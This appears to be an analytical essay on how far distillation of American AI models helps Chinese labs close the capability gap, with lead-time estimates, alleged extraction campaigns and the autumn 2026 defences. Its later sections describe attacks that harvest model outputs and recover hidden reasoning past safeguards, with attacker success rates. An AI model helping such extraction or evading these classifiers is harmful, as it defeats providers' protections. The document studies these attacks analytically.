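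Toner told the Senate that OpenAI and Google had also reported such campaigns, although they compete with the same Chinese companies. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert on 8 September naming six Chinese developers that they said had systematically drawn on American models since 2024. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) relies on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 in which researchers describe how they distilled leading models. Together, these sources make it likely that Chinese developers have trained extensively on American models' outputs, but they provide much less evidence of how far behind those developers would be if they hadn't.

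### From sixteen times the compute to thirteen months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much Chinese laboratories catch up through distillation, or training on a rival's outputs. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started with computing power. The top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

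A simple formula shows what these numbers imply. If each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead, then

$$\text{lead} = k \log_2(\text{compute ratio})$$

Sixteen is four doublings, so $k$ is $13/4 = 3.25$ months. Winning back 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as much compute. Other values for distillation give quite different leads:

| Distillation is worth | Effective compute ratio | Months won back | Remaining lead |
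|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16 | 0 | 13 months |
| 2 times the compute | 8 | 3.25 | 9.75 months |
| 4 times | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 2 | 9.75 | 3.25 months |

All three multiples could pass for Epoch's "several-fold", so the evidence on compute savings is compatible with anything from about three to ten months.

IFP's remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. Factors other than distillation could also explain the catching up, so this match does not confirm IFP's estimate. Chinese companies may use their chips more efficiently, learn from published research, or spend a smaller share of their compute on serving customers. If those factors together narrowed the gap by four months, distillation would need to account for only about two.

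The 13-month estimate is also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute raised scores by about 40% less among large models than in their full sample. If IFP's assumed effect of compute were too high by the same proportion, the 16-fold advantage would be worth about 8 months rather than 13, and almost nothing would be left to attribute to distillation.

IFP based its estimate of distillation's share partly on the R1 experiments, which differ in several ways from distilling a rival's model. DeepSeek had unrestricted access to R1, whereas a company that distils Claude has to collect what it can through a service that tries to stop it. The student models were also smaller than R1 and learned mainly to reason, while Moonshot or Alibaba wants a large, general-purpose model. On the other hand, DeepSeek's student models had no reinforcement learning after distillation,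 and a company that adds it may get more out of the same data. ChinaTalk calls the evidence useful but scarce, and says that other estimates are close to IFP's but vary a good deal.

### What if Chinese developers could not follow at all?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. It added IFP's figure of about 6.5 months to the observed gap of seven months. Because it relies on IFP's figure, the estimate is close to IFP's own total of 13 months and does not independently confirm it.

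The figure may be too low by its author's own reasoning. Adding the author's two-month correction for models that American companies hold back gives 15 to 16 months. The author also suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of the ways they benefit from being behind. ChinaTalk compares followers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. For example, sellers of practice environments and specialised datasets charge the leading laboratories a premium when these are new, and often sell them to others for much less a few months later.

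Both estimates probably overstate how much a follower would lose without distillation, at least after a period of adjustment, because they count every month distillation now saves as a month lost. Alibaba could instead spend the money on human experts, build more of its own practice problems or use the outputs of open-weight models.

ChinaTalk's best evidence that training on a rival's outputs matters comes from programming, the field where it judges Chinese models to be closest to American ones. MiniMax's alleged campaign, which made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, concentrated on coding agents, and Alibaba's alleged campaign also targeted software engineering. Distillation could explain why the gap is smallest there, but so could the companies' own reinforcement learning, which works well on code because programs can check it automatically.

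### What followers still have to do themselves

Distillation alone can't easily explain a good reasoning model. Epoch AI repeats Lambert's point that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower therefore still needs the environments, software and chips to run it.

By January 2025, DeepSeek had shown that it could make advances of its own. R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples to imitate, and OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users anyway. DeepSeek also invented GRPO and the memory-saving method MLA. ChinaTalk accepts that China has produced some outstanding innovations, especially in efficiency, but argues that the US has produced far more and that Chinese innovations also spread to American labs.

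A follower's own reinforcement learning may still depend on the leader's model. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments, and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, supply solutions and judge answers. In February it said DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model. If so, these companies know how to run reinforcement learning, and Claude's outputs saved them some of the slow work of preparing for it.

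A distilled model can also surpass the original on some tasks if the company does its own training. A White House memorandum from April said that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. One example from a personal blog is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because a company can train a model further with reinforcement learning after it has learned to imitate the original.

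Claude Mythos is a better test of whether techniques spread. Anthropic did not release it to the general public, and in September the company reported no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If a Chinese or open-weight model matches Mythos at cyberattacks, its developer will probably have worked out much of the training itself, though outputs from Anthropic's public models could have helped.

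### The new defences

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced stronger protection against distillation in the autumn of 2026. They hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to look for attempts to extract it, and investigate coordinated groups of accounts. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that early evidence showed distillers collecting around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system's false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

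OpenAI measured how often automated attackers could recover reasoning that its models were supposed to keep hidden. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

Both companies tested their own defences. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so a fall in its figures could partly mean that distillers have become harder to spot. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic expects them to adapt. The exact size of the reduction also matters. Epoch estimates that MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens. A 90% cut from that level would leave 10 billion, more than twice what the R1 distillation used, and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

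It is too early to see an effect on the capability gap. Tom's Hardware forecast a longer Chinese lag, citing a report in The Information that DeepSeek was having trouble with the new defences, but the tighter rules on renting chips could also lengthen the lag. Chinese models released that autumn could also have used data their developers had collected before October. Even if every Chinese developer had stopped improving on 12 October, the lag would have grown by only about two months by mid-December, and Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was uncertain by about two months in either direction.
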